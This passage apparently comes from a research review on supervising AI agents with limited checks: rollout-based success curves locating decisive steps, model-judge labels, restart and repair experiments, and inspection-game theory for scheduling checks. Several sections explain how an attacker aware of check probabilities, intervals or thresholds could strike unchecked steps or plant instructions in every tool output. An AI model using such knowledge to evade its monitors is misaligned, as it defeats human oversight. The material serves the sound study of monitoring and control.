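These checks are necessary because a restored environment can look right and still behave differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved state exactly and behaved like one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final results agreed in all 24 cases,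 so comparing only those results would have missed the problem.

Shen and colleagues spread their 15,576 rollouts over five stages.

| Stage | What the researchers ran | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 rollouts at the start, every 5 steps up to step 50, every 10 steps after that, and just before the end | 5,240 |
| Bisection | 8 more halfway between neighbouring points that differed by at least 0.25, repeated until the drop lay between consecutive steps | 1,648 |
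| Confirmation | up to 32 on each side of the largest drop | 3,384 |
| Point of no return | up to 24 at points where no rollout had succeeded | 2,728 |
| Labeled steps | at least 16 before and after each step that a model judge had marked | 2,576 |

Bisection resembles the halving search for pivotal tokens, but the screening points make it less likely to miss a drop that a later rise cancels out.

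The point of no return comes with a statistical certificate. If none of n rollouts succeeds, the upper limit on V at 95% confidence is

1.645² / (n + 1.645²)

For 24 rollouts the limit is 2.71 / 26.71 = 0.10, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.15. A single success in 24 raises the limit to 0.19, and the point fails the test. The certificate therefore shows that the chance of success was very probably below 15%, but it doesn't show that the agent could no longer succeed. In two runs, V was so low at the start that the researchers could certify the point of no return before the agent had taken a step.

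### Cliffs and erosion

To describe the shape of a failure, Shen and colleagues calculate its concentration:

C = largest drop / sum of all drops

Rises count as zero. A failure is a cliff if C is at least 0.5 and erosion if it is lower. In the hypothetical five-step run near the start, the largest drop was 0.38 and the drops added up to 0.70, so C = 0.38 / 0.70 = 0.54, and the failure is a cliff. If 0.04 of that loss had come at step 3 instead of step 2, C would be 0.34 / 0.70 = 0.49, making it erosion. Many real runs lie near this boundary, so the two labels make the division look sharper than it is in the curves.

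Sampling error makes the estimates jump up and down, which creates apparent drops that never happened. The researchers therefore fitted each set of estimates with a curve that can only stay level or fall. On simulated runs, this raised the share of shapes they classified correctly from 49% to 92%. However, the fitted curve also erases real recoveries, such as one in a run on Django, a framework for building websites, where two of eight rollouts succeeded from step 60 and all eight succeeded from step 70.

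Of the 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion, with a median C of 0.39. On a curve that never rises, the drops add up to the starting value, so the largest drop is C times that value. By this calculation, the largest drop was about 0.18 in the median run and reached 0.2 in only 16 of the 47. Four of the 17 cliffs started with V at 0.12 or less, and their largest drops were at most about 0.06. Preventing one of those drops would have gained a supervisor very little, even though it accounted for most or all of the run's loss.

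One of the clearer cliffs occurred in a run on a bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. At step 24 the agent decided that a security change in Python had caused the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. V fell from 6 successes in 16 to 2 in 24. A run on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows erosion. From step 5, 6 of 8 rollouts succeeded. The agent's chances then fell gradually over about twenty steps while it pursued a wrong theory about how one function handled missing numbers. No single step accounted for more than a fifth of the loss.

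### When the largest drop comes

The decisive step, defined here as the step with the largest measured drop, came 28% of the way through the median run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first code edit. The agent had usually adopted a wrong explanation of the bug before it changed anything, so a supervisor who reviews only edits will often see the problem too late.

The kind of action is less helpful for identifying decisive steps. Reads, such as opening a file or searching for a word, made up 81% of decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps. A read was only slightly more likely to be decisive than the average step, and checking every read would use most of the monitoring budget.

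The median gap from the decisive step to the point of no return was six steps overall, two for cliffs and 13 for erosion. A check every ten steps would fall within the gap in at least half of the eroding runs, but would usually miss a gap of two steps. Evenly spaced checks therefore seem better suited to erosion, provided the supervisor can recognise a failing run.

Some of the late drops reflect the step limit. A rollout from step 80 has only 20 steps left, and 31% of all rollouts ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues screened ten runs again, allowing a full 100 steps from every restart point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four, including two where it moved to the end.

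The researchers repeated the whole study with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that succeeded in 34% of its attempts. Its 60 failed runs took 20,720 rollouts and looked similar overall, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median decisive step at 27% of the run. The point of no return came later, a median of 19 steps after the decisive step. But 58% of the rollouts ran out of steps, well above the researchers' preset limit of 35%, so these curves partly measure how slowly the agent works.

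The median also doesn't show a group of very late failures. In nine of the smaller model's 60 runs, the largest drop came at the last step, where the agent submitted its work. These nine are almost half of its cliffs. The fitted curves put V between 0.41 and 0.91 just before submission, so the agent would often have succeeded if it had tried that step again. None of the larger model's runs failed this way. A single check before submission could therefore help one agent a great deal and another hardly at all, even on the same kind of task.

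### Labels and drops disagree

Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the complete runs and asked them to identify the first mistake, using the prompt from the Traverse benchmark. The models named a step in 162 of their 188 answers and reported no mistake in the other 26.

| Position of the labeled step | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
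| After the point of no return | 43 |

At 66% of the labeled steps, V did not fall. The seven labels at the largest drop came from only three runs. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tended to mark a step too early, often one where the agent stated its full theory. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 tended to mark a later step, where the agent acted on the theory.

The 66% figure is hard to interpret because V was estimated from only 16 rollouts on each side of a step. A step that doesn't change V will show no measured drop anywhere from 57% of the time, when V is 0.5, to 100% of the time, when V is zero. A step that lowers V from 0.5 to 0.4 will also show no measured drop about a third of the time. So the measurements can't rule out small losses at many of the labeled steps, but they do rule out large ones at most of them, since measured V fell by 0.2 or more at only nine of the 162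 labels.

Exact matches were also rare partly because the curves don't reliably locate the decisive step. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, even the full schedule picked the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore have matched the measured step in roughly 28% of runs, but the real judges matched it in only 4% of their answers. In an earlier simulation, the procedure came within one step of the true position in 94% of large cliffs, defined as drops of at least 0.4, but only one of the 47 real runs had a drop of that size.

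A human annotator with a software engineering background did little better than the models. The annotator read 30 of the failed runs and ten successful ones without knowing which were which. They found no mistake in seven of the failed runs and labeled a step in the other 23. Two of those labels fell at the largest drop, three before it, eight after it, and ten after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues had rollouts on both sides of ten of the labeled steps, and V did not fall at five of those ten. The study had only one annotator, so it doesn't show how much another careful reader's labels would have differed.

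The labels still contain some information. On average, the step a GPT-6 judge labeled and the steps immediately before and after it accounted for 16% of the run's total loss, compared with 14% for the human's labels and 4% for a random step and its neighbors.

A label can also be correct where V hardly changes. As with single tokens, this happens when the agent was almost certain to make the mistake. The error is real, but V drops sharply only where the agent does worse than it usually does.

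### What starting over gains

Shen and colleagues next asked whether the curves could tell a supervisor when to abandon a run and start the task again. A fresh start at step t has only 100 − t steps left. If R(b) is the share of fresh attempts that succeed within b steps, the restart point is the first step at which

R(100 − t) − V(t) ≥ 0.10

In one run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, V had fallen to zero by step 19, while 75% of fresh attempts succeeded within the remaining 81 steps, so starting over was better than continuing.

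The researchers used the curves and the original attempts to calculate the expected success of several rules. The last column covers all attempts at the affected tasks, including those that succeeded without help.

| When the agent starts over | Failed runs restarted | Average step | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 47 | – | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 30 of 47 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
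| Largest drop | 47 of 47 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 47 of 47 | 43 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 46 of 47 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 46 of 47 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 36 of 47 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| o3's label | 34 of 47 | 44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 47 of 47 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Starting over at the measured restart point raises success from 0.44 to 0.57, while starting over at any judge's label lowers it. However, the results in the column for failed runs weaken the case for careful timing. In those runs, starting over at the labels from the two GPT-6 judges does slightly better than starting over at the measured restart point, and always starting over at step 10 does best.

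The difference comes from how successful runs were treated. Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a supervisor using the curves would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They did not make that assumption for the judges. Both GPT-6 judges found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting there throws away a success. The published figures imply that the step-10 rule would reach about 0.6 if it could also spare every successful run, which is at least as good as the measured restart point. Most of the gain thus seems to come from knowing that a run will fail. Once a supervisor knows that, the exact restart step matters much less, as long as it leaves time for a fresh attempt.

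The researchers also carried out real restarts. For each of the 30 runs with a restart point, they started eight fresh attempts, each with the number of steps the original run had left. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing the original runs.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where the agent has not yet done anything and starting over is the same as continuing. Those restart points exist only because two estimates of the same probability happened to differ. The per-run results allow a separate count:

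| Restart point | Runs | Chance if the run continued | Success of fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27% | 26% |
| Later | 17 | 25% | 49% |

The first group showed no gain, as expected. In the second, starting over nearly doubled the success rate. That figure is probably a little too high, because the rule picks moments when the estimate of V is low, and some of those estimates will be low by chance. Even so, this is the best evidence in the study that abandoning a failing run can raise the chance of success.

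For the smaller model, the calculated gain at the restart point was only 0.05, because a fresh attempt adds little when the agent rarely succeeds and often needs all 100 steps.

Both agents come from the same model family and worked on the same benchmark, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply to stronger agents or other kinds of work.

### Replacing one action instead of starting over

Other experiments return to the middle of a failed run and change something there. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a simulated back office in which agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock for an online shop. They showed 62 failed runs, with an average of 66 steps, to 13 models. Each model picked a step and supplied one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent finish five times. They scored each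 correction by

repair = success after the new action − success after the agent's original action at the same step

The second term removes recoveries that would have happened anyway. These were common. Agents that were restarted at random steps with no correction still succeeded 28% of the time.

The corrections raised success by between 32 and 51 percentage points, depending on the model, although no two models differed reliably. The chosen steps came, on average, 80% of the way through the run, much later than the largest drops in the coding runs. The two results are compatible. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a supervisor can make it read the policy at step 5 or correct the payment at step 40. V may have fallen at step 5, but step 40 can be just as good a place to intervene, and the error is easier to see there.

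One run shows how much the exact step can matter. An agent that had to compensate a customer for late deliveries left something out of its final email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five after its original email. Two others made it look up an overlooked order at step 34, which raised successes from zero to three. Another changed the refund at step 42, just before the email, and lowered successes from three to zero.

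Agreement with other models was again a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that other models most often chose in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth for repair. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43.

These results are more favourable to model judges than the coding study's, probably because the type of intervention differed. Canale and Soulis told the models that every run had failed, so there were no successful runs to spoil. The models also supplied the correct action, whereas an agent given a fresh start can make the same mistake again. Nearly all the runs came from small models that failed the same task repeatedly, which suits a benchmark of repairs but provides little evidence about rare failures by stronger agents. When the researchers tried to collect such failures from a model that passed 92% of its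 tasks, none were repeatable enough to use.

Some failures may need more than one correction. All 13 models failed to repair the same five of the 62 runs. *CausalFlow* (2026), which also replaces single steps, found a small repair for 42.7% of failed runs, though for some of those runs it predicted the outcome instead of re-running the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the agent's own policy and can divide the blame among interacting steps, but it was validated only on artificial examples where the cause was known.

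Restart experiments can also show whether early mistakes cause later ones, which is hard to tell from annotated records. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a test in which coding agents tried to fix several bugs in the same software, one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they worked on the code left by earlier repairs. Earlier damage, not just task difficulty, must therefore explain a good part of the later failures.

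### Rewinding, and the cost of a curve

Starting over also discards whatever the agent got right. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's messages and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) keeps useful edits when it begins a new attempt. The success curves suggest when keeping earlier work would help. In the Requests run, 6 of 16 rollouts from step 24 succeeded. After the mistake at step 25, 75 steps remained, and none of the eight original attempts at the task had succeeded within that many, so going back one step would have been much better than starting again. In the matplotlib run, V was 0.28 before the wrong turn at step 6 and 0.25 for a fresh attempt, so the choice would hardly have mattered.

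On desktop software, even returning an agent to a chosen step is difficult. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) replays the agent's recorded actions up to that step, but small differences in the timing of the interface can make the replay diverge from the original run. The researchers retried each replay up to three times and excluded the runs where it still failed.

Computing a curve takes too much computation to do while an agent is working. Each curve took about 277 rollouts, not counting those that tested the judges' labels, and a supervisor could finish the task many times over with the same computation. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute that needs less computation to train agents that answer questions. It measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer after each step and tries alternatives where that likelihood falls most. This requires the correct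 answer in advance, which a supervisor of a live run does not have. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) avoids that requirement by comparing a run in progress with earlier successes and failures on the same task, but its method predicts how the run will end and does not identify the step that decided it.

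## The theory of spreading a limited number of checks over a run

A supervisor who knew exactly how risky each step was would still have to decide where to use a few checks. The best schedule depends on whether the danger comes from chance errors or from an attacker who can plan around the checks. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) similarly distinguish inspection games, which involve a strategic adversary, from quality control, which does not.

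### Two rules for placing checks

Let p be the probability of an error at a step, d the loss it causes, and q the probability that the supervisor checks that step. Assume for now that losses at different steps add up and that a check always catches and repairs an error at the step it examines. For chance errors,

expected loss = Σ p_t d_t (1 − q_t)

A check at step t saves p_t × d_t, so the supervisor should check the steps where this product is largest and has no reason to randomise.

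An attacker who knows the check probabilities strikes where d_t(1 − q_t) is largest. (Here d is the expected loss from an unchecked attack, so it already allows for attacks that fail.) The supervisor therefore wants to make the largest of these values as small as possible, and the solution is

q_t = max(0, 1 − v/d_t)

where v is set so that the probabilities add up to the number of checks. Every step with some chance of a check then has the same remaining loss, v. If one step had more, the supervisor could gain by moving some probability to it from the others. Steps where d is below v need no checks, because the attacker can do better elsewhere.

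Take a hypothetical run of five steps with one check.

| Step | d | p | p × d | q against an attacker | Loss if attacked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The value of v comes from (1 − v/10) + 2(1 − v/4) = 1, which gives 3.33. The two rules produce very different schedules:

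| Schedule | Expected loss from chance errors | Loss from the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.5 | 10 |
| Always step 3 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Always step 1 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Each step equally often | 2.0 | 8 |
| Randomised (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 0) | 1.93 | 3.33 |
| Step 1 in 60% of runs, step 3 in 40% | 1.72 | 4 |

Always checking step 3 works best against chance errors but is useless against the attacker, who attacks at step 1. A supervisor who faces both dangers needs a compromise, such as the schedule in the last row, which does as well against an attacker as always checking step 1 and does better against chance errors.

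The attacker's best reply is also to randomise, striking step 1 in a sixth of runs and steps 2 and 3 in five-twelfths each. The attacker mostly avoids step 1 because it gets most of the checks. Step 1 would therefore look fairly safe in records of past attacks, but a supervisor who responded by moving checks away from it would give the attacker a reason to strike there more often.

A second check per run halves the attacker's best result to 1.67. The probabilities of checking the first three steps become 0.83, 0.58 and 0.58. The supervisor can achieve these by checking steps 1 and 2 in five-twelfths of runs, steps 1 and 3 in another five-twelfths, and steps 2 and 3 in the rest.

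### What the attacker wants and knows

Problems of this kind are called security games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use them to place police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights. When one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in the five-step example, the defender does equally well whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities. The supervisor can therefore publish the probabilities, but has to keep secret the steps randomly chosen for the current run.

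Attackers may value the steps differently from the supervisor. If the attacker in the example gains equally from every step, the supervisor can check each step about a fifth of the time, but step 4 slightly less than the others. The attacker then strikes step 4, and the expected loss is about 0.8 instead of 3.33. This is risky, because an attacker who wanted to cause the greatest loss would strike step 1 and raise the expected loss to 8.

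Korzhyk and colleagues also found that many of their results do not hold when the attacker can hit several targets. An instruction planted in every tool output is an attack of this kind. If the attacker strikes all five steps and each successful strike does its own damage, the total loss is 10 with step 1 always checked, 12 with the randomised schedule, and 16 with equal checking.

### Inspection games

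During a long run, the attacker may also be able to see the checks as they happen and count how many are left. Dresher studied this situation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) for treaties such as a nuclear test ban, where an inspector can investigate only a few of many seismic events. Researchers have since applied inspection games to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

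In Dresher's basic game, the violator can break the rules once and knows how many inspections remain. Let G(n, m) be the inspector's expected payoff with n periods and m inspections left. An undetected violation costs the inspector 1, catching one earns b, and full compliance is worth 0. Each period is then a small game with these payoffs to the inspector:

| | Violator complies now | Violator acts now |
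|---|---|---|
| Inspect | G(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| Don't inspect | G(n − 1, m) | −1 |

Once the inspections have run out, the violator acts freely, so G(n, 0) = −1. If there are enough inspections for every remaining period, the violator complies, so G(n, n) = 0. Working backwards from these two cases gives all the other values.

With two periods, one inspection and b = 1, an inspector who inspects in the first period with probability x has an expected payoff of −x against a violator who waits and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 against one who violates in the first period. These are equal when x = 1/3, so the inspector should inspect in the first period a third of the time and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The expected loss is then 1/3.

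*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the solution for any number of periods. With a single inspection, every period has the same probability of being inspected except the last, which has 1 + b times that probability. For five periods and b = 1, the first four each have probability 1/6 and the fifth has 1/3. The last period needs a higher probability because a violator who reaches it with the inspection unused knows the inspection is coming, so they comply and avoid the penalty.

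With m inspections, the probability of inspecting in the first of n periods is

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i), summed from i = 0 to m

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For ten periods, two inspections and b = 1, this gives 10/56, or 18%. If b is zero, it becomes m/n, here 20%, and every choice of periods is equally likely. Equal probabilities are also optimal when the violator has to act at some point, as Ferguson and Melolidakis show in *On the Inspection Game*. An anonymous attacker who plants text on a web page probably loses little if a supervisor finds it, so b may often be close to zero.

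Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best schedule in this game does not depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know what happened in the uninspected periods, which suits a supervisor who can't tell whether the unchecked steps were clean. However, the rewards in this model depend on whether a violation is the first, second or third, not on when it happens, so the result does not cover a run in which a violation at step 1 is worth ten times as much as one at step 5.

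### Announcing the schedule

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce the probabilities of inspection in advance. The violator has promised to comply, so it cannot announce a plan to cheat. The inspector's announcement helps when both sides would rather avoid a caught violation, because the inspector wants to deter violations more than to catch them.

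Suppose the game has two periods and one inspection, and that when a violation is caught, the inspector loses 0.5 and the violator loses 1. Without an announcement, the inspector again inspects first a third of the time, the violator acts at once two-thirds of the time, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.67. If the inspector publicly commits to the same probability, the violator does no better by acting while the inspection is unused than by waiting. Von Stengel shows that the violator will then wait, since the inspector could otherwise raise the probability slightly and make waiting the better choice. The violator then acts only if the inspector inspected in the first period, so the inspector's expected loss falls to 0.33. The violator's expected gain is 0.33 with or without the announcement.

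The announcement works only if the violator believes it. An inspector who expects compliance in the first period would prefer to save the inspection for later, and if the violator suspects this, the violation will go ahead. Software that draws its checks at random can make the commitment more convincing, provided nobody can switch the checks off to save money. The announcement also deters only attackers who learn of it and mind being caught.

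### A teacher with limited advice

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested a similar problem by experiment. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner by telling it which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. They compared four ways of using the advice. Early advising uses it all in the first states the student meets. Importance advising saves it for states in which

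I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

is above a threshold, where Q is the teacher's estimate of each action's value. Mistake correcting adds the condition that the student has announced a wrong action. Predictive advising replaces the announcement with a guess by a model trained on the student's past behaviour.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could advise 1,000 times over the student's 1,000 training games, and one good game takes about 2,000 moves. When teacher and student used the same detailed description of the game, early advising did no better than no advice. Importance advising helped, predictive advising helped more, and mistake correcting helped most. This order fits the rule for chance errors, since importance corresponds roughly to d and a known mistake raises p to 1.

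Predictive advising depended on good predictions. In Pac-Man, it did well when its guesses were right about 80% of the time or more, but did slightly worse than importance advising for a teacher whose guesses were right only 61% of the time. In Mountain Car, a simpler task in which the states differ less in importance, the guesses were right about half the time and the differences between methods were smaller. Torrey and Taylor also reported results for the best of ten thresholds for each pair of agents, which favours the selective methods over early advising, which has no threshold to adjust.

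The case for advising early does not carry over directly to supervised agents, because a student remembers its advice, whereas an agent may learn nothing from a correction during a run. Mistake correcting also requires the teacher to monitor the student constantly, as *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The teacher limits only how often it intervenes, while a supervisor often has to limit how often it checks as well.

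### Imperfect checks and false alarms

If a check catches a problem with probability r, it prevents an expected loss of r × p × d from chance errors. When r is the same at every step, the ranking of the steps doesn't change. Against an attacker, the remaining loss at a step is d(1 − rq), so the best checking probabilities depend on r. In the five-step example with r = 0.8, they are 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10 for the first three steps, and the attacker can cause a loss of 3.67. Less reliable checks can call for concentrating more of the checking on one step. Once r falls to 0.6 or lower, the supervisor should always check step 1. With r = 0.5, checking step 1 every time still leaves a loss of 5 there, which is more than the attacker could cause at any other step.

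A supervisor may also be able to vary the effort put into each check. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses how an inspector should allocate effort between two parties. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should put all of it into one party chosen at random. If each unit adds less, the inspector should divide it. Suppose the chance of detection is the square of the effort. Splitting one unit evenly between two steps gives 25% at each, while putting it all into one step at random gives 50% on average. If the chance is the square root of the effort, splitting gives 71% at each, and putting it all into one step still gives 50% on average. Wide coverage therefore works better when a quick look finds most problems, and checking fewer steps in depth works better when problems show only after a full investigation.

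False alarms reduce the value of checking steps that rarely go wrong. If a check wrongly stops a sound step with probability f, at a cost of c, its net saving against chance errors is

r p d − (1 − p) f c

With perfect detection, f = 0.1 and c = 2, the saving at step 2 of the example falls from 0.20 to 0.01, while the saving at step 3 falls only from 1.20 to 1.06. False alarms need not undermine deterrence. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side still complies with an announced procedure that sometimes raises false alarms.

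### Checks that find earlier problems

In Dresher's game, an inspection finds only a violation happening at that moment. A supervisor who reads the record of a run may find a problem that began many steps earlier, and the damage then depends on how long it went unnoticed. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solved a game of this kind for nuclear and chemical plants. The inspector makes one interim inspection during the year and a final one at the end. The interim inspection reveals any violation that began before it. The operator chooses when to begin a violation and wants it to go undetected for as long as possible.

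If the interim inspection can happen at time 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the final one is at time 5, the inspector should choose the four interim times with probabilities 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 and 0. The operator can then expect a violation to last 2.17 periods, compared with 2.5 if the four times were equally likely and 3 under the best fixed time. When there are many possible times, the inspector never schedules the interim inspection in roughly the last 37% of the year, because the final inspection will soon catch any violation that begins then. So a guaranteed review at the end of a run frees the other checks for earlier steps, as long as the damage grows with time. The review doesn't help with a payment or a deletion that does all its harm at once.

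Krieger points out that engineers face essentially the same problem when they plan for a machine to fail unnoticed at the worst possible time. So the second rule can also suit a supervisor who expects no attacker but has no idea when errors will occur.

### Errors that carry forward

The first rule adds up separate losses, but in many runs a single error is fatal and later errors make no difference. In the earlier example of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a fatal error, a perfect check of one step raises the chance of success from 59.9% to 63.0%, whichever step it covers.

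Early checks are more valuable when early errors cause later ones. Suppose that in the five-step example an uncaught error at step 1 raises the risk at each of steps 3, 4 and 5 from 0.3 to 0.9. That error adds 0.6 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 3.6 to the expected loss, so checking step 1 saves 0.05 × 13.6 = 0.68 instead of 0.5. Checking step 3 still saves more, 1.32, because errors at step 1 are rare. The possibility of serious knock-on effects therefore doesn't by itself justify an early check.

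A supervisor can also move checks during a run, for example to the steps just after a mistake, where Rahman and colleagues found that further errors are much more likely.

### Steps whose importance is unknown

Rollouts can estimate the importance of a step after a run, but a supervisor usually has to decide whether to check it before knowing what comes next. Suppose that p × d is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 at each step, and the supervisor learns it only when the step arrives. Let W_k be the expected saving from one unused check with k steps left. Then W_1 = 1/2 and

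W_k = (1 + W_{k−1}²) / 2

The supervisor should use the check if the current step is worth more than W_{k−1}, the expected saving from waiting. In a run of five steps, the thresholds are 0.74, 0.70, 0.63, 0.50 and 0, so the supervisor becomes less selective as the run goes on. The expected saving is 0.78, compared with 0.50 for checking a random step and 0.83 for a supervisor who could see all five values in advance. Not knowing the later values therefore reduces the expected saving only slightly, as long as the supervisor can judge the current step accurately. However, an attacker who knew the thresholds could look for harmful steps that score just below them.

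### The cost of reading the context

A reviewer often has to read much of a run before judging any one step. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* extends Torrey and Taylor's work by counting the attention the teacher has to pay as well as the advice it gives. Suppose that checking a step costs one unit of effort, after a fixed cost for getting to know the run. For chance errors in the five-step example, the saving per unit of effort is:

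| Steps checked | Total saving | No fixed cost | Fixed cost of 3 | Fixed cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.155 |
| All but 2 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.177 |
| All five | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.179 |

If understanding a run takes no fixed effort beyond checking its steps, a supervisor of many similar runs should check step 3 in as many of them as possible. If the fixed effort is 3 units per run, checking two steps in fewer runs is better. Above 7.5 units, the supervisor does best to pick some runs at random and check every step in them. Selecting steps saves little effort if most of it goes into understanding the run.

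### When uniform checking is the right choice

Uniform checking can mean giving every step the same random chance of a check or placing checks at regular intervals. Equal random chances are best against an attacker who can do the same damage at every step, since the second rule then gives every step the same q. They also give the best guarantee when the attacker knows which step matters most and the supervisor doesn't. If any of the five steps could be the one worth 10, the attacker can cause a loss of 10 × (1 − the smallest q). The smallest of five probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/5, so no schedule can guarantee a loss below 8, and equal random chances guarantee a loss of no more than 8.

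Regular intervals suit chance errors that are equally likely at any time, do damage at a steady rate and remain visible to later checks. If checks divide a run of T steps into gaps of length g_1, g_2 and so on, with a final check at the end, an error goes unnoticed for an average of

Σ g_i² / (2T)

steps, which is smallest when the gaps are equal. In a run of 60 steps, checks after steps 20 and 40 give an average of 10, while checks after steps 10 and 20 give 15. An attacker who knew the intervals could strike just after a check, so regular spacing is a poor defence against deliberate attacks.

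If errors are random and a check can catch them only at the step where they occur, choosing which steps to check with any better-than-chance ranking works better on average than checking uniformly. The ranking must be better than chance for the particular agent being checked, and the one that Liu and colleagues transferred between Pong agents was worse than chance.

Random checks are also the supervisor's only way to find out whether a ranking has gone wrong. If step t has a known chance q_t of being checked, the number of errors found there divided by q_t estimates how many occurred. No such estimate is possible for steps that are never checked. In the five-step example, the supervisor could check step 3 in 80% of runs and a random step in the other 20%. The expected loss from chance errors rises only from 1.30 to 1.44, and every step has at least a 4% chance of being checked. Over 10,000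 runs, step 5 would be checked about 400 times, enough to estimate its error rate to within about 5 percentage points.

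## Tests of monitoring and intervention at selected steps

A supervisor can monitor only some steps, or monitor every step and intervene at only a few. Most recent experiments test the second approach. In them, an inexpensive automatic monitor reads the whole run as it unfolds, and the supervisor has to limit interventions because each one can ruin a run that was going well.

### Help at every step of a run

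Li and colleagues ran the most complete test. Their trial of four kinds of help, described earlier, covered even the steps that no trigger would have selected. They recorded one run by each of two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on 932 tasks. The tasks involved operating apps through code (AppWorld), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each time, they replayed the run up to the chosen step and added one message.

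The message was a reflection on the goal by the agent's own model, a critique by a checker that could inspect the environment, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on notes about past failures. This took about 82,000 continuations. The effect of help of kind m at step t is

Δ_m(t) = final score with help at step t − final score of the original run

When a run would have succeeded without help, Δ can only be zero or negative. On AppWorld, help at a random step lowered the average score of such runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help. Qwen solved 65.5% of the tasks without help. If a supervisor gave Qwen the most disruptive kind of help in every run, the damage to these successful runs would lower its overall score by about 21 points. The help would have to turn 61% of the failures into successes to offset that loss.

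The researchers also computed 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty at each step, mostly from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Together, these measures separated failed from successful AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

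Uncertainty measures were much worse at finding the step where help would work than at detecting failing runs. The measures that were best at one task were not the best at the other, and for Qwen the two rankings of measures were negatively correlated (−0.41). P(True), the probability that the agent's model assigns to its own step being correct, was the most consistent at finding useful steps. For advice based on past failures, its ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit. Each of the 14 measures ranked the steps in roughly the wrong order in at least a quarter of the failed runs.

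Finding the first mistake did not identify the best time to help either. In Gemma's AppWorld runs that help could have saved, a judge with hindsight tended to place the first error in the last third of the run, but help worked best in the middle. Help also worked less well at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. In Canale and Soulis's back-office runs, useful corrections came much later, but the correcting models knew the run had failed and replaced the faulty action outright.

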